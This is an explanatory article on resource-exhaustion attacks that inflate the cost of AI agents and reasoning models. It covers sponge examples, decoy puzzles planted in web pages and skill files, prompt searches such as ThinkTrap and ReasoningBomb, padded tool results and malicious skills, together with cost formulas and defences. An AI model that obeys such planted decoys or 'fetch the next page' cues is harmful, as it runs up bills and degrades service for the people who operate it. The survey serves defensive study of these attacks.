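# Resource exhaustion attacks on AI agents, and what the economics of spam teaches about making attackers pay

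## What does an AI agent spend, and who can make it spend more?

A resource exhaustion attack makes a computer system use up a limited resource, such as processor time, memory, network capacity or money. The best-known kind is the denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with requests until it stops responding. AI agents are a newer target. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and repeats the process, and someone pays for each round. An attacker who can make the rounds longer or add more of them can increase the victim's bill without stealing anything.

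### The cycle and the bill

The language model inside an agent only turns text into more text. An ordinary application, called the host, does the rest. The host assembles the context, which is the text the model will read, from the user's task, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a request for an outside program or service to do something such as search the web or read a file. Many hosts connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The host carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which picks the next action. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops it.

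An agent session is expensive because the model rereads all the earlier steps at each call, and the provider charges for them again.

Providers meter text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Input tokens are everything in the model's context, and output tokens are everything the model writes, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer and that the user may never see. Agents also use paid tools and machine time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists prices for all four in *Pricing*. On Claude Opus 5.5, a model meant for long-running agent work, a million input tokens cost $4 and a million output tokens cost $20. A thousand web searches cost $10, and an hour of a hosted agent session costs 8 cents.

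Suppose an agent on Opus 5.5 answers a question by running one search and opening two web pages, which takes four model calls. Say the first context holds 3,000 tokens, and each round adds 500 tokens that the model wrote and a tool result of 2,500 tokens, Anthropic's figure for an average web page. Each call bills the whole context again, so the four calls use 3,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 input tokens, a total of 30,000, which costs 12 cents. The 2,000 output tokens cost 4 cents, the search 1 cent, and three minutes of session time less than half a cent. The total is a little over 17 cents.

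Providers reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it, which is called prompt caching. On Opus 5.5, reading cached tokens costs 20 cents per million instead of $4, though storing them costs $5 per million. Caching would bring the example down to just under 12 cents. These discounts are growing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in September in Anthropic's price for cached text on its top model. That model's successor costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input and the same 20 cents for cached input, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But new text costs full price or more the first time, and an outsider can supply new text. If one of the two web pages had been a research paper in PDF form, which Anthropic puts at about 125,000 tokens, reading it once would have cost 50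 cents, nearly three times the price of the whole session without caching.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran coding agents built on eight models through 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a chatbot about code, and input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a narrower spread, a factor of 1.34, when it reran identical task descriptions. Either way, a session that costs double the usual amount is weak evidence of an attack.

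### Who pays

Under metered billing, the model provider charges the account holder. This is often a company that runs an agent for the public, and visitors pay nothing to ask it questions.

A flat subscription shifts the cost of extra tokens from the user to the provider, up to any usage cap in the plan. Past the cap, the subscriber temporarily loses access. Gizmodo reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's Pro plan gave access to GPT-5.5 Pro for $200 a month, while developers using GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API paid $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

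Some organisations run a model on their own machines. They have no token bill, and apart from electricity, the hardware costs much the same whether it is busy or idle. Wasted work first uses up spare capacity. After that, everyone's requests slow down, or the owner buys more machines.

### From denial of service to denial of wallet

Attacks that run up a victim's bill are older than AI agents. Cloud computing let companies rent machines by use and add more automatically when traffic rose. In the winter of 2008–09 Christofer Hoff, a security architect at Unisys, saw that attackers could use this to hurt a company financially by sending it traffic. *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009) brought Hoff's name for this, "economic denial of sustainability", to a cloud computing mailing list. *OBESEUS* (Fortaine, 2010) reproduces Hoff's explanation, which calls ordinary distributed denial of service "blunt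 force trauma" and the economic kind "death by a thousand cuts". Hoff's example was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that browses an online shop and never buys anything. Each visit is a legitimate request and the volume may look normal, but the shop's cloud bill goes up while its sales don't. To notice, the shop would have to match requests against completed purchases, and Hoff thought few applications could do this.

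Several people on Cohen's list objected that none of this was new. One recalled that in the early days of personal computers, hackers took revenge on companies with bad customer support by advertising their toll-free numbers as free sex lines. Another compared it to click fraud, in which someone clicks on advertisements to waste the advertiser's money, but pointed out that Google and Yahoo had accepted responsibility for dealing with click fraud, whereas Amazon left its cloud customers to protect themselves. The threat was still hypothetical in February 2009, when the blog post *How to Blow Up a Cloud* reported no known cases. Wang, Xi and colleagues later demonstrated in *Abusing Public Third-Party Services for EDoS Attacks* that attackers could carry out such attacks at very low cost.

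The phrase "denial of wallet" became common with serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions and the cloud provider runs them on demand, charging for the time each run takes. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" to the point of financial exhaustion. Using providers' price lists and a function that shrinks a phone photo in about three seconds, they calculated that a botnet of 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, would cost the function's owner roughly $40,000 in a month. They knew of no publicly recorded attack when they wrote.

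Denial of wallet differs from denial of service in that it exhausts the budget, according to *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024). A denial-of-service attack takes a website down, so its owner finds out at once. Under denial of wallet, the site keeps serving everyone, including the attacker, so the bill grows. Kelly and colleagues thought slow attacks lasting between one and six months would work best, since they look like ordinary growth in traffic. They also saw that the two attacks can turn into each other. If the owner sets a hard limit on usage, the attacker can use it up and leave legitimate users without service.

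Language models came into this history through OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for applications built on large language models widened the entry for denial of service into "unbounded consumption". OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. Its examples include denial of wallet and copying a model by collecting its answers, though copying is a different problem from a large bill.

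OWASP (2026) moved unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth in the new edition of its LLM Top 10, released in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now centres on the gap between what an attack costs the attacker and what it costs the victim, and it lists stolen credentials and manipulated workflows among the causes. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from recorded incidents, so the rise is better evidence of practitioners' concern than of losses.

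### How many times more?

Researchers usually report the strength of these attacks as an amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by some baseline. The choice of baseline can change the result by a factor of ten thousand.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 243 agent sessions, some under attack and some benign, on six families of models. Their largest factor is 14,293, which is the total number of input tokens in a session divided by the number in its first model call. Any long session scores high on this measure, with or without an attacker. The harmless 17-cent session above has a factor of 10, because it began with 3,000 tokens and read 30,000 in all.

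At list prices, the most expensive session under attack in the same paper cost $3.404 and the most expensive benign session $0.025, a factor of about 136. This at least compares attacked sessions with unattacked ones, but it uses only the most expensive of each, and the benign sessions had a different task. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues held both kinds of session to four turns, and their most direct attack raised the cost to between 1.25 and 1.31 times that of the matching benign run. Fixing the number of turns prevents the attacker from prolonging the session, which is one of the main ways to raise its cost, so this figure probably understates what an attacker could do to an agent with no such limit.

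An owner can use the comparisons with benign sessions to estimate what an attack would add to the bill. The figure of 14,293 mostly reflects how far a session can grow from a small start.

### Two ways in

Kelly's botnet attacks a service by sending it costly requests. Public-facing agents and chatbots are open to the same attack, and the attacker may not need a botnet, because a single well-chosen question can make a language model produce a very long answer. Zhang and colleagues describe one such attack, ThinkTrap, which draws long outputs from commercial models using only ordinary access. In a separate test on a self-hosted model, it slowed the service down.

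In an attack by content, the victim's own agent retrieves the malicious content. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent whose operator had already connected it to a remote document service, where an attacker now controls what the service returns. When a user asks for a report, the agent queries the service as usual and gets a plausible page with extra padding and a cue to request the next page, which it then does. The host keeps each page in the context, so the victim pays for it again at every later call, and the cost of the session rises faster than the number of pages. The attacker has no password or account with the victim and runs no code on the victim's machines. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker already controls the document service. They don't estimate how often attackers gain that control or explain why they would want to use it this way.

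In both kinds of attack, attackers cause, in the words of OWASP's new edition, "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Email has had the same imbalance for decades. A spammer sends a million messages for very little money, and the recipients and their mail providers have to carry, filter and delete them. A reply to Cohen in 2009 had already made the comparison, in effect calling Hoff's attack "HTTP spam", after the protocol that carries web traffic. The people who fought email spam tried to push the burden back onto the sender by demanding computation, a good reputation or money before they would accept a message. The victim of an attack by request can make similar demands before responding, because a stranger is asking for something, but in an attack by content the victim's own agent makes the request. Can victims shift the burden back to the attacker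 in either case, and would it stay there once attackers knew about the defence?

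## How can one input make a single model call cost many times more?

Two inputs of the same length can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turned this difference into an attack, using inputs designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. The paper predates reasoning models and agents, but it already contained the idea behind most later attacks on a single call, which is to make the model write far more than it needs to.

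### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues found two ways to make a model do more computation on an input. One is to lengthen the sequences it processes. A translation model splits its input into tokens and writes the translation one token at a time until it produces an end marker. Each new token takes another pass through the network, and each pass depends on all the tokens so far. An attacker can increase the number of input tokens without adding characters, because the software that splits text keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into pieces. A single typo in a 16-letter word increased it from four tokens to seven. Odd input can also make the model write a very long translation. Longer input adds computation to each of the extra passes, so energy use grows faster than the length of either the input or the output.

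The other way is to defeat a hardware optimisation. Some specialised chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero. Many of a network's intermediate values, called activations, are zero because a common component replaces every negative number with zero. An input that produces fewer zeros makes these chips do more multiplications.

Shumailov and colleagues used two methods to search for such inputs. A genetic algorithm starts with a pool of random sentences or images, measures how much time or energy each one takes, keeps the top tenth, and splices and mutates those to make the next pool. The attacker only has to send inputs and time the responses. The gradient-based method uses the network's parameters to calculate which changes to an input would most increase the network's activations. This requires full access to the model, and the researchers used it only on images because they,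 unlike text, can be changed by tiny amounts.

On language models, sponge examples often raised energy use and response time about 30-fold compared with natural text of the same size. The increase varied by task, from little more than double on some tests of language understanding to about 30-fold on English-to-German translation. Even random strings, which require no search, raised energy use 13.5-fold in one test. On image models the increase was only 1–3%, because those models resize every picture to the same dimensions and perform the same steps on it, so the attacker can only make more of the activations nonzero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later described simpler attacks on image models that work about as well and take a fraction of the time to compute.

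Shumailov and colleagues also tried the genetic search on Microsoft's Azure translation service, without knowing how it worked inside. With 50-character inputs, they raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. This 6,000-fold increase compares the slowest response under attack with the average response to natural text. The researchers paid for the experiments, which took about 200,000 queries. Reusing sponge examples from another model was less effective, raising energy use only two to three times between translation models.

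Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack into training. An attacker who controls a few of the model's updates, perhaps because the owner has outsourced the training, can make the finished model use more energy on every input. They found that this can almost cancel the benefit of hardware accelerators, and that cleaning a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford. SkipSponge, a later variant, alters a finished model's parameters directly, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026).

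### Decoy problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, write more of it when a problem seems to need more work. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker puts a harmless but laborious puzzle, called a decoy, into a web page or file that the victim's application will read. The model works through the puzzle, then answers the user's real question, and the user sees nothing unusual.

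They state the goal formally. Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens the model writes when it receives a question q and a retrieved text z. The attacker looks for an altered text z* that maximizes the expected value of R(q, z*) while keeping the answer about the same as it was with z. The goal uses an expected value because the model writes a different amount each time it runs. The answer must stay about the same to hide the attack, since a user who gets a wrong answer may start looking for the reason.

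The attack has four stages, and the first is choosing a decoy problem. Problems that are harder for people don't necessarily make a model write more. Averaged over OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a simple Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a Sudoku consists of many small steps that the model can check. It fills in a number, finds a contradiction, goes back and tries again. On an olympiad problem, the model often can't check whether a step is right, so it goes back less often. This is a hypothesis, but it fits another of their observations, that a model given an overly elaborate decoy skipped most of the calculation and simply assumed that the results agreed. The gap also varies by model. o1 wrote more than three times as much for the Sudoku as for the olympiad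 problems, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote only about a third more.

In the second stage, the attacker gives a language model some of the best decoys so far and has it write new variants. The attacker then measures how many reasoning tokens each variant triggers, repeating the measurement because the counts are noisy, and uses the best variants in the next round. This is similar to the genetic search for sponge examples, except that a language model produces the mutations.

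In the third stage, the attacker writes instructions that give the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy and keep it out of the answer. Some attempts failed at this stage. In one, the model judged the request inappropriate, ignored the decoy and answered the question. In the last stage, the attacker places the decoy. A general decoy fits on any page, so an attacker can spread it widely with little effort. A tailored decoy is tied to the subject of one page, so removing it risks removing information the model needs.

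In the main results, the altered text made nine models reason more than they did on the same questions with unaltered text. The increase ranged from 3 to 13 times on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers from Wikipedia pages, and from 13 to 46 times on SQuAD, which has questions about short Wikipedia passages. It ranged from about 1.4 to 12 times on MuSR, a set of longer stories, such as murder mysteries, that call for several steps of deduction.

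The attack multiplied o1's reasoning tokens by far more on SQuAD than on FreshQA, mainly because SQuAD's baseline is lower. The count went from 570 to 7,150 on FreshQA and from 160 to 7,440 on SQuAD, an increase of about 7,000 tokens each time. At $20 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5, that increase would cost 14 cents, nearly as much as the whole four-call session priced in the previous section. These figures are for general decoys. In a smaller test on FreshQA, an optimised and tailored decoy multiplied GPT-5's reasoning by 27.7.

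The attack had little effect on accuracy on FreshQA, where no model's score changed by more than five percentage points. On the murder mysteries, however, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini's from 60% to 50%, so users might notice something wrong on harder tasks.

Attacks using images worked less well. Kumar and colleagues added distracting details, such as facts in less widely spoken languages, to images of everyday things like apples and cats. Reasoning rose 1.5 times on Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 times on GPT-5 and 2.7 times on Kimi K2.6.

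They also planted decoys in the README files, program code and "skill" files that coding agents read. A skill file tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Their abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times for these agents, but nothing in their results supports that number. The largest average they report is 12.7 times, for the open-source agent OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 with a poisoned skill file, where reasoning went from 722 tokens to 9,175. One OpenCode run reached 45 times, but the average is a safer figure than a single run.

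The same kind of file multiplied reasoning tokens by 4.3 on OpenAI's Codex and by 2.8 on Anthropic's Claude Code. Reasoning tokens were only part of the cost. The agents sometimes wrote extra scripts to solve the decoy, and their output tokens rose roughly fourfold. The finished programs still passed all their tests, so a developer who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong.

Newer models did not resist the attack better. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. These are absolute counts, so we can't tell from them whether the increase over ordinary use has also grown.

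### Defences against decoys

Kumar and colleagues first tried three commercial and open-source guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's input for harmful requests and attempts to break the model's rules. None of them flagged the attack, which is unsurprising because a maths exercise is neither.

They then tried using a second language model to process the retrieved text before passing it to the reasoning model. The second model either filtered the text, keeping only the passages relevant to the user's question, or paraphrased all of it. Their results on MuSR were as follows.

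| Condition | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 540 | 60% |
| General decoy, no defence | 3,710 | 100% |
| General decoy, filtering | 3,030 | 0% |
| General decoy, paraphrasing | 250 | 50% |
| Tailored decoy, filtering | 450 | 30% |
| Tailored decoy, paraphrasing | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed completely against the general decoy. The answers were entirely about the decoy, so the filter had apparently kept the puzzle and removed the story. Against the tailored decoy, filtering brought reasoning back to normal but halved accuracy (the paper's table gives 30%, its text 40%). Paraphrasing did better, holding reasoning to at most 1.5 times the baseline, though accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points.

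These accuracy figures are not very reliable. Accuracy on murder mysteries rose from 60% to 100% when the attack ran without a defence, which suggests a small sample, since a decoy should not make a model better at solving them. Kumar and colleagues also report no results for filtering or paraphrasing unaltered text, so it's hard to say how much these steps would reduce accuracy in normal use.

Paraphrasing also costs money. The inputs in FreshQA average more than 7,000 tokens, nearly all of them from retrieved text, and rewriting a page of that length takes about as many output tokens as the decoy added. An application that paraphrased everything with its main model would pay roughly what an attack costs for every page, including the harmless ones. A cheaper model could do the rewriting, but it would still have to preserve the details that the answer depends on.

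### Searching for a prompt that won't stop

An attacker who can send requests to a service directly doesn't need to plant anything in a document, but finding a prompt that reliably produces a very long response is difficult and costs money. Two recent attacks have made this search much cheaper than it was for the sponge examples, which took 200,000 queries.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, assumes an attacker who can only send text and see how long the response is. Because trying combinations of tokens one by one would take far too long, the attacker's program searches over lists of 20 numbers and uses a fixed procedure to turn each list into a 20-token prompt. It sends the prompt, measures the length of the response, and moves towards the lists that produced longer responses.

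Li and colleagues budget the search in tokens because the attacker pays by the token. On four of the eight models they tested, 10,000 tokens were enough to find a prompt that produced 4,096 tokens of output, the most their tests allowed. The other four needed up to 100,000 tokens. At the prices of the time, a search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1 and 44 cents on an OpenAI model, the most expensive example. The prompts seldom worked on unrelated models, most of which answered them with fewer than 800 tokens. An attacker therefore has to repeat the search for each new target, but at these prices that is hardly an obstacle.

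*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs no queries to the target during its search for prompts. A search like ThinkTrap's slows down as it succeeds, because better prompts take longer to answer. On the researchers' own server, the wait grew from 23 seconds to 191 as the prompts improved. ReasoningBomb predicts the length of the reasoning instead of waiting for a response. A small network takes the internal state of an open model just after it has read a prompt, and estimates in about 0.2 milliseconds how long the model would reason. A second language model learns, by trial and error against these estimates, to write short puzzles that score highly. The attacker needs suitable hardware and full access to an open model, but gets a supply of varied prompts that also work on models whose internals are secret, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

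Liu and colleagues report two very different amplification factors. The larger, 286.7, is the number of tokens the model wrote divided by the number in the prompt. The prompts averaged only 60 tokens, so almost any long response would give a high factor, and ordinary problems from a mathematics competition reached 97. The smaller factor, between 6 and 7, is the output under attack divided by the average output on two sets of harmless questions. It is a better measure of the extra cost, but it depends on which harmless questions a service normally gets. The strongest version of the attack produced 18,759 tokens on average, which is 16 times the average for the harmless set of short factual questions and 4.4 times the average for the other set. It is only 1.6 times the average for the competition problems, so an attacker with no technical skill could get much of the effect by copying problems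 from an old exam.

ReasoningBomb is harder to detect than some earlier attacks that used gibberish or very long prompts. The detectors Liu and colleagues tried caught every prompt from two older attacks but only 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's. However, it seems to work poorly when placed in content the model reads while answering another request. When Kumar and colleagues tested it this way against o1, reasoning increased by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with 14.6 for their own attack. This is probably because ReasoningBomb's puzzles are written to be the user's whole request, and a model doesn't need to solve them to answer a different one.

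An attacker who pays for each token would mostly run up their own bill. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a flat subscription that limits the number of messages, with the attacker spreading requests over several accounts. In their simulation, 10% of requests were malicious, the service cut off every response at 32,000 tokens, and the attackers used 64.3% of the computing time. Honest users completed about half as many requests as before. The attackers' share implies that each malicious request took about 16 times as much computing as an ordinary one, which is the ratio when ordinary requests are short factual questions. If ordinary requests came from the harder of the two harmless sets, the attackers' share would be closer to a third.

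### What caps and reasoning budgets prevent

The simplest defence against a long response is to stop it. Shumailov and colleagues proposed doing this in 2020 by measuring how much time or energy natural inputs take, setting a threshold above that, and returning an error when an input exceeds it. Providers and developers can now cap the number of tokens a model writes in one call. Some services also let developers choose how much reasoning the model does.

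A cap on output tokens limits how much a single call can cost. At $20 per million tokens, a call capped at 32,768 output tokens can't cost more than 66 cents in output, whatever the prompt. That rules out the endless generation that ThinkTrap was designed to cause. It is hard to set the cap much lower without cutting off honest requests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, short factual questions drew about 1,200 tokens on average, competition mathematics about 11,900 and the attack about 18,800. A cap of 12,000 would remove at least a third of the attack's output, but it would also cut off many honest solutions before they reached an answer, and the customer would still pay for the unfinished text. Decoys often stay well under such a cap. Fable 5, for example, wrote only 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, fewer than it might need for an ordinary maths problem.

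Even a strict cap on response length may not protect a server with limited capacity. Li and colleagues sent ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute to a small model on a server with four consumer graphics cards. With responses of up to 32,768 tokens, the server ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference to its speed, and even at 256 tokens it slowed down badly. Only a cap of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, kept it stable. These thresholds don't apply to a large provider, which has far more capacity, but they show that an attacker can overload a small server by writing very little.

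Making requests take turns worked better. On a larger server, Li and colleagues let each request generate about a thousand tokens, then sent it to the back of the queue. This stopped one attacker from monopolising the machine, but it also slowed honest users with long tasks, and several attackers at once could still clog the queue. Taking turns doesn't save money for a customer who pays by the token, because the wasteful request still generates all its tokens eventually.

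Reasoning budgets are more promising for such a customer, but the evidence is limited. Kumar and colleagues tested effort settings only on o1, a model from 2024. Their attack raised reasoning from 810 tokens to 10,180 on high effort, and from 350 to 4,940 on low effort. The low setting roughly halved the reasoning tokens used under attack, even though the attack multiplied them by slightly more (14.3 times against 12.6). None of the three teams tested these settings on a model released in 2026, so it is unclear how much the settings save now.

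Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the application set the budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any retrieved text, so that the attacker can't influence it. They haven't tested this. If a simple factual question got 1,000 reasoning tokens, a decoy could add at most 2 cents of reasoning at the Opus 5.5 price. The approach should work best when the application can tell from the question how much reasoning the answer needs. It can't tell that from a request to fix a bug in a large program, so it would have to allow a generous budget, and a decoy could make the model use all of it. The budget also applies to each call separately, and an agent may make dozens.

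## How can a tool result make a whole session expensive?

The host resends the whole context at each call, so a web page that an agent opens at its second step adds to the bill at every later step. An attacker who can lengthen the page, or get the agent to request another one, raises the price of every later call. A cap on a single call doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes or how much text the model reads in each.

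Hosts keep old results because later steps often need them. When Zhang and colleagues deleted earlier results in tests on two providers' models, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results with each provider.

### The cost of carrying a result

Suppose a session starts with a context of P tokens and every tool result adds T tokens. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives the total input over N calls:

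N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The term N(N − 1)/2 is the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1), which adds up the number of results in the context at each call. With 20 calls, a starting context of 2,000 tokens and results of 3,000 tokens each, the model reads 40,000 + 190 × 3,000 = 610,000 input tokens, although the tools returned only 57,000. At the Claude Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million input tokens, that costs $2.44. If each result is ten times larger, the model reads 5.74 million tokens and the cost rises to $22.96.

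The number of calls matters even more than the size of the results. With results of 3,000 tokens, doubling the calls from 20 to 40 nearly quadruples the total, to 2.42 million tokens. A result also costs more the earlier it arrives. In a 20-call session, a 30,000-token result costs $2.28 if it arrives after the first call, because it is included in 19 later calls, but only 12 cents if it arrives just before the last call.

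The formula leaves out the model's output, which also stays in the context, so real totals are somewhat higher. P can also be large before any tool returns a result. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), which measured agents that were not under attack, found that prompt size grew roughly in proportion to the number of enabled tools, because the host resends the tools' descriptions at every call.

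Zhang and colleagues tested this repetition on GPT-5.5. Their agent looked up a three-page document, which took four model calls, and the search tool added 400 tokens of padding to each result it padded. When it padded only the first result, each later call read about 400 tokens more than in an ordinary session. When it padded every result, the excess was 404 tokens at the second call, 812 at the third and 1,214 at the fourth. The total of 2,430 extra tokens is close to the 2,400 given by the formula. The agent completed its task in all eight sessions, so the user would have noticed nothing. Eight sessions is a small sample, however, and two of them had unusable token counts.

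The context stops growing when it reaches the model's limit. With 30,000-token results, it would exceed a 200,000-token limit at the eighth call, so the host has to end the session, drop old text or summarise it. If the session continues, no call can cost more than one with a full context, so the total cost then grows only in proportion to the number of calls.

### What caching changes

Prompt caching makes it much cheaper to resend earlier text. Opus 5.5 cache prices are $5 per million tokens to store and 20 cents per million to reread. If the earlier text is still in the cache at every call, storing the 20-call session's 59,000 tokens once costs just under 30 cents, and rereading 551,000 tokens costs 11 cents. The total is 41 cents, about a sixth of the price without caching. With the larger results, caching cuts the cost from $22.96 to $3.89.

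Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the session still reads the same number of tokens, and the rereading still grows with the square of the number of calls. In a short session with caching, most of the cost is for storing new text. Rereading becomes the larger cost at about 50 calls. A 200-call session with 3,000-token results would cost about $15 with caching, which is 37 times the cost of the 20-call session for ten times as many calls. Without caching, it would cost about $240, or 99 times as much as the 20-call session.

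### An attack through an approved tool

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study controls only what an already connected service returns. They see the requests that reach this service and can adapt the next result to them, but can't change the user's task, the host's settings or the budget. Checking tools by name or address doesn't help, because the operator has already approved this service.

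An attacker can raise the cost of a session in three ways. Longer results increase T in the formula. Requests for detailed analyses make the model write more, at the higher output price. Cues to fetch another page increase N. Zhang and colleagues built six attacks using these methods, and the costs of the attacks at list prices were as follows.

| Attack | What the tools return | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions over 10 cents |
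|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary results | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |
| Direct | Padding and a cue to call again | $1.293 | $3.404 | 14 of 16 |
| Changing format | Padding whose form and length vary | $1.074 | $2.994 | 12 of 14 |
| Several tools | Cues that send the agent from one tool to the next | $0.359 | $1.066 | 2 of 3 |
| Delayed | Small results at first, large ones later | $0.582 | $0.715 | 17 of 19 |
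| Long output | Requests for lengthy writing | $0.062 | $0.808 | 1 of 3 |
| Scheduled | Growing results that report low confidence and ask for the next page | $0.083 | $1.368 | 5 of 14 |

The table covers the 78 sessions that had a list price, and most of the 243 sessions in the main experiment had none. The median attack session cost 71.5 cents, about 50 times as much as the median benign session. That is a fairer comparison than the factor of 136 between the two most expensive sessions, though the tasks still differed and these prices leave out any caching discount.

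The delayed attack is harder for a monitor to notice early on, but no session under it cost more than 72 cents. This fits the formula, because padding that arrives late raises the cost of fewer calls.

Agents sometimes stopped early. On Llama 3.3, all nine sessions under the direct attack ended within two turns. Their median amplification factor, again measured against the first call's input, was 39.8, slightly below the 42.3 of benign sessions. The delayed attack kept the same model working longer and reached an average factor of 386, against 23 for the direct attack. Across models and attacks, the average factor was strongly correlated with the average number of turns (0.79). The logs of the 243 sessions don't include the maximum number of turns the test program allowed, so it is hard to tell how much the damage depended on a generous limit.

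### Why 14,293 is so large

Dividing the formula by P gives the amplification factor that Zhang and colleagues use:

N + N(N − 1)/2 · T/P

A small P makes this factor very large. The 20-call session with 3,000-token results has a factor of 305 when it starts with 2,000 tokens. If it started with 100 tokens, the factor would be 5,720, even though the session would read 6% fewer tokens and cost less. On Mistral-Large, the model that produced the factor of 14,293, even benign sessions had a median factor of 23.7.

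The matched four-turn test, in which the increase was only 1.25 to 1.31 times, limited the attacker because N(N − 1)/2 in the formula is 6 with four calls, compared with 190 with 20 calls. The delayed attack added almost nothing in four turns, and on one provider its sessions cost 12% less than the benign ones.

Before caching discounts, the benign sessions in the same test cost 1.56 and 1.66 times what Zhang and colleagues calculated for the same steps without any history.

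### Tools that hold back the answer

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool that makes the agent do most of the writing. It looks like a legitimate tool and eventually returns the same data. First, though, it prompts the agent to call it several times and include a long list of numbers in each call. If the agent shortens the list, the tool rejects the call and prompts it to try again.

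The tests capped each response at 16,384 tokens, but the attack got around the cap by spreading its output over several calls, and the sessions averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens. The lists also stay in the context, so they are billed again as input on each later call. If an agent wrote 10,000 tokens in each of six tool calls and then answered, the output would cost $1.20 on Opus 5.5, and rereading the lists would add 84 cents without caching. The paper's amplification factors count only the output.

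An automated search chose the tool's wording to maximise the expected number of output tokens while keeping the chance of a correct answer above a set minimum. The search makes small edits to the text, tests each version on sample queries and runs more trials on the promising ones. On the model Qwen-3-32B, it raised average output from 37,425 tokens with handwritten text to 65,273, and the share of sessions in which the attack worked and the answer was still right from 51% to 80.5%.

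The largest increase in output was by a factor of 658, for Mistral-Large on one set of queries. It averaged 87 tokens on those queries with the honest tool and 57,255 under attack. The smallest factor was 65.5, for Seed-32B, whose output rose from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. The attack on Seed-32B would therefore have cost the victim more, despite the smaller factor. The factors differ mainly because some models wrote very little without the attack.

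The attack would also have slowed down anyone running a model on their own hardware. It roughly halved how fast a server with eight high-end graphics processors handled other users' work. The memory that holds sessions in progress went from under 1% full to a peak of between 35% and 74%.

All of this happened in a simulator, but Dong, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried the same attack on a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run themselves and extend with skills from a public registry. They replaced a legitimate skill for fetching the latest BBC headline with a malicious one, and ran the assistant on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The legitimate skill used about 28,000 tokens of context. The malicious skill still delivered the headline, but used about 125,000 tokens in one configuration and 190,000 in another.

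The March 2026 version of their paper reports this as a 6 to 7 times amplification, although 125,000 divided by 28,000 is only about 4.5. Output rose much more, from 425 tokens to about 14,000, so the bill would have risen by more than the reported factor suggests. The paper gives one figure for each configuration, with no sign of repeated runs. This is weak evidence because Bai and colleagues found that coding agents' costs varied by a factor of two between runs on the same problem.

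When the skill required a list of 1,000 numbers, the real agent made mistakes, and the skill rejected its calls. On the third attempt, the agent wrote a one-line program to produce the list, an option the simulator didn't offer. After that, the agent wrote about 30 tokens per call instead of about 1,000. Dong and colleagues describe how an attacker could block this shortcut, but they don't include that block in their experiments.

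In a third configuration, which required 2,000 numbers in each of five rounds, the agent never got the headline from the skill. It reported that the skill's verification was faulty, then tried the honest skill, searched the web, killed stuck processes and retried. The session used 249,000 tokens, nearly nine times the baseline, and took more than 11 minutes. An attack can therefore use more of the victim's tokens when it fails than when it succeeds, so counting only successful attacks understates the damage.

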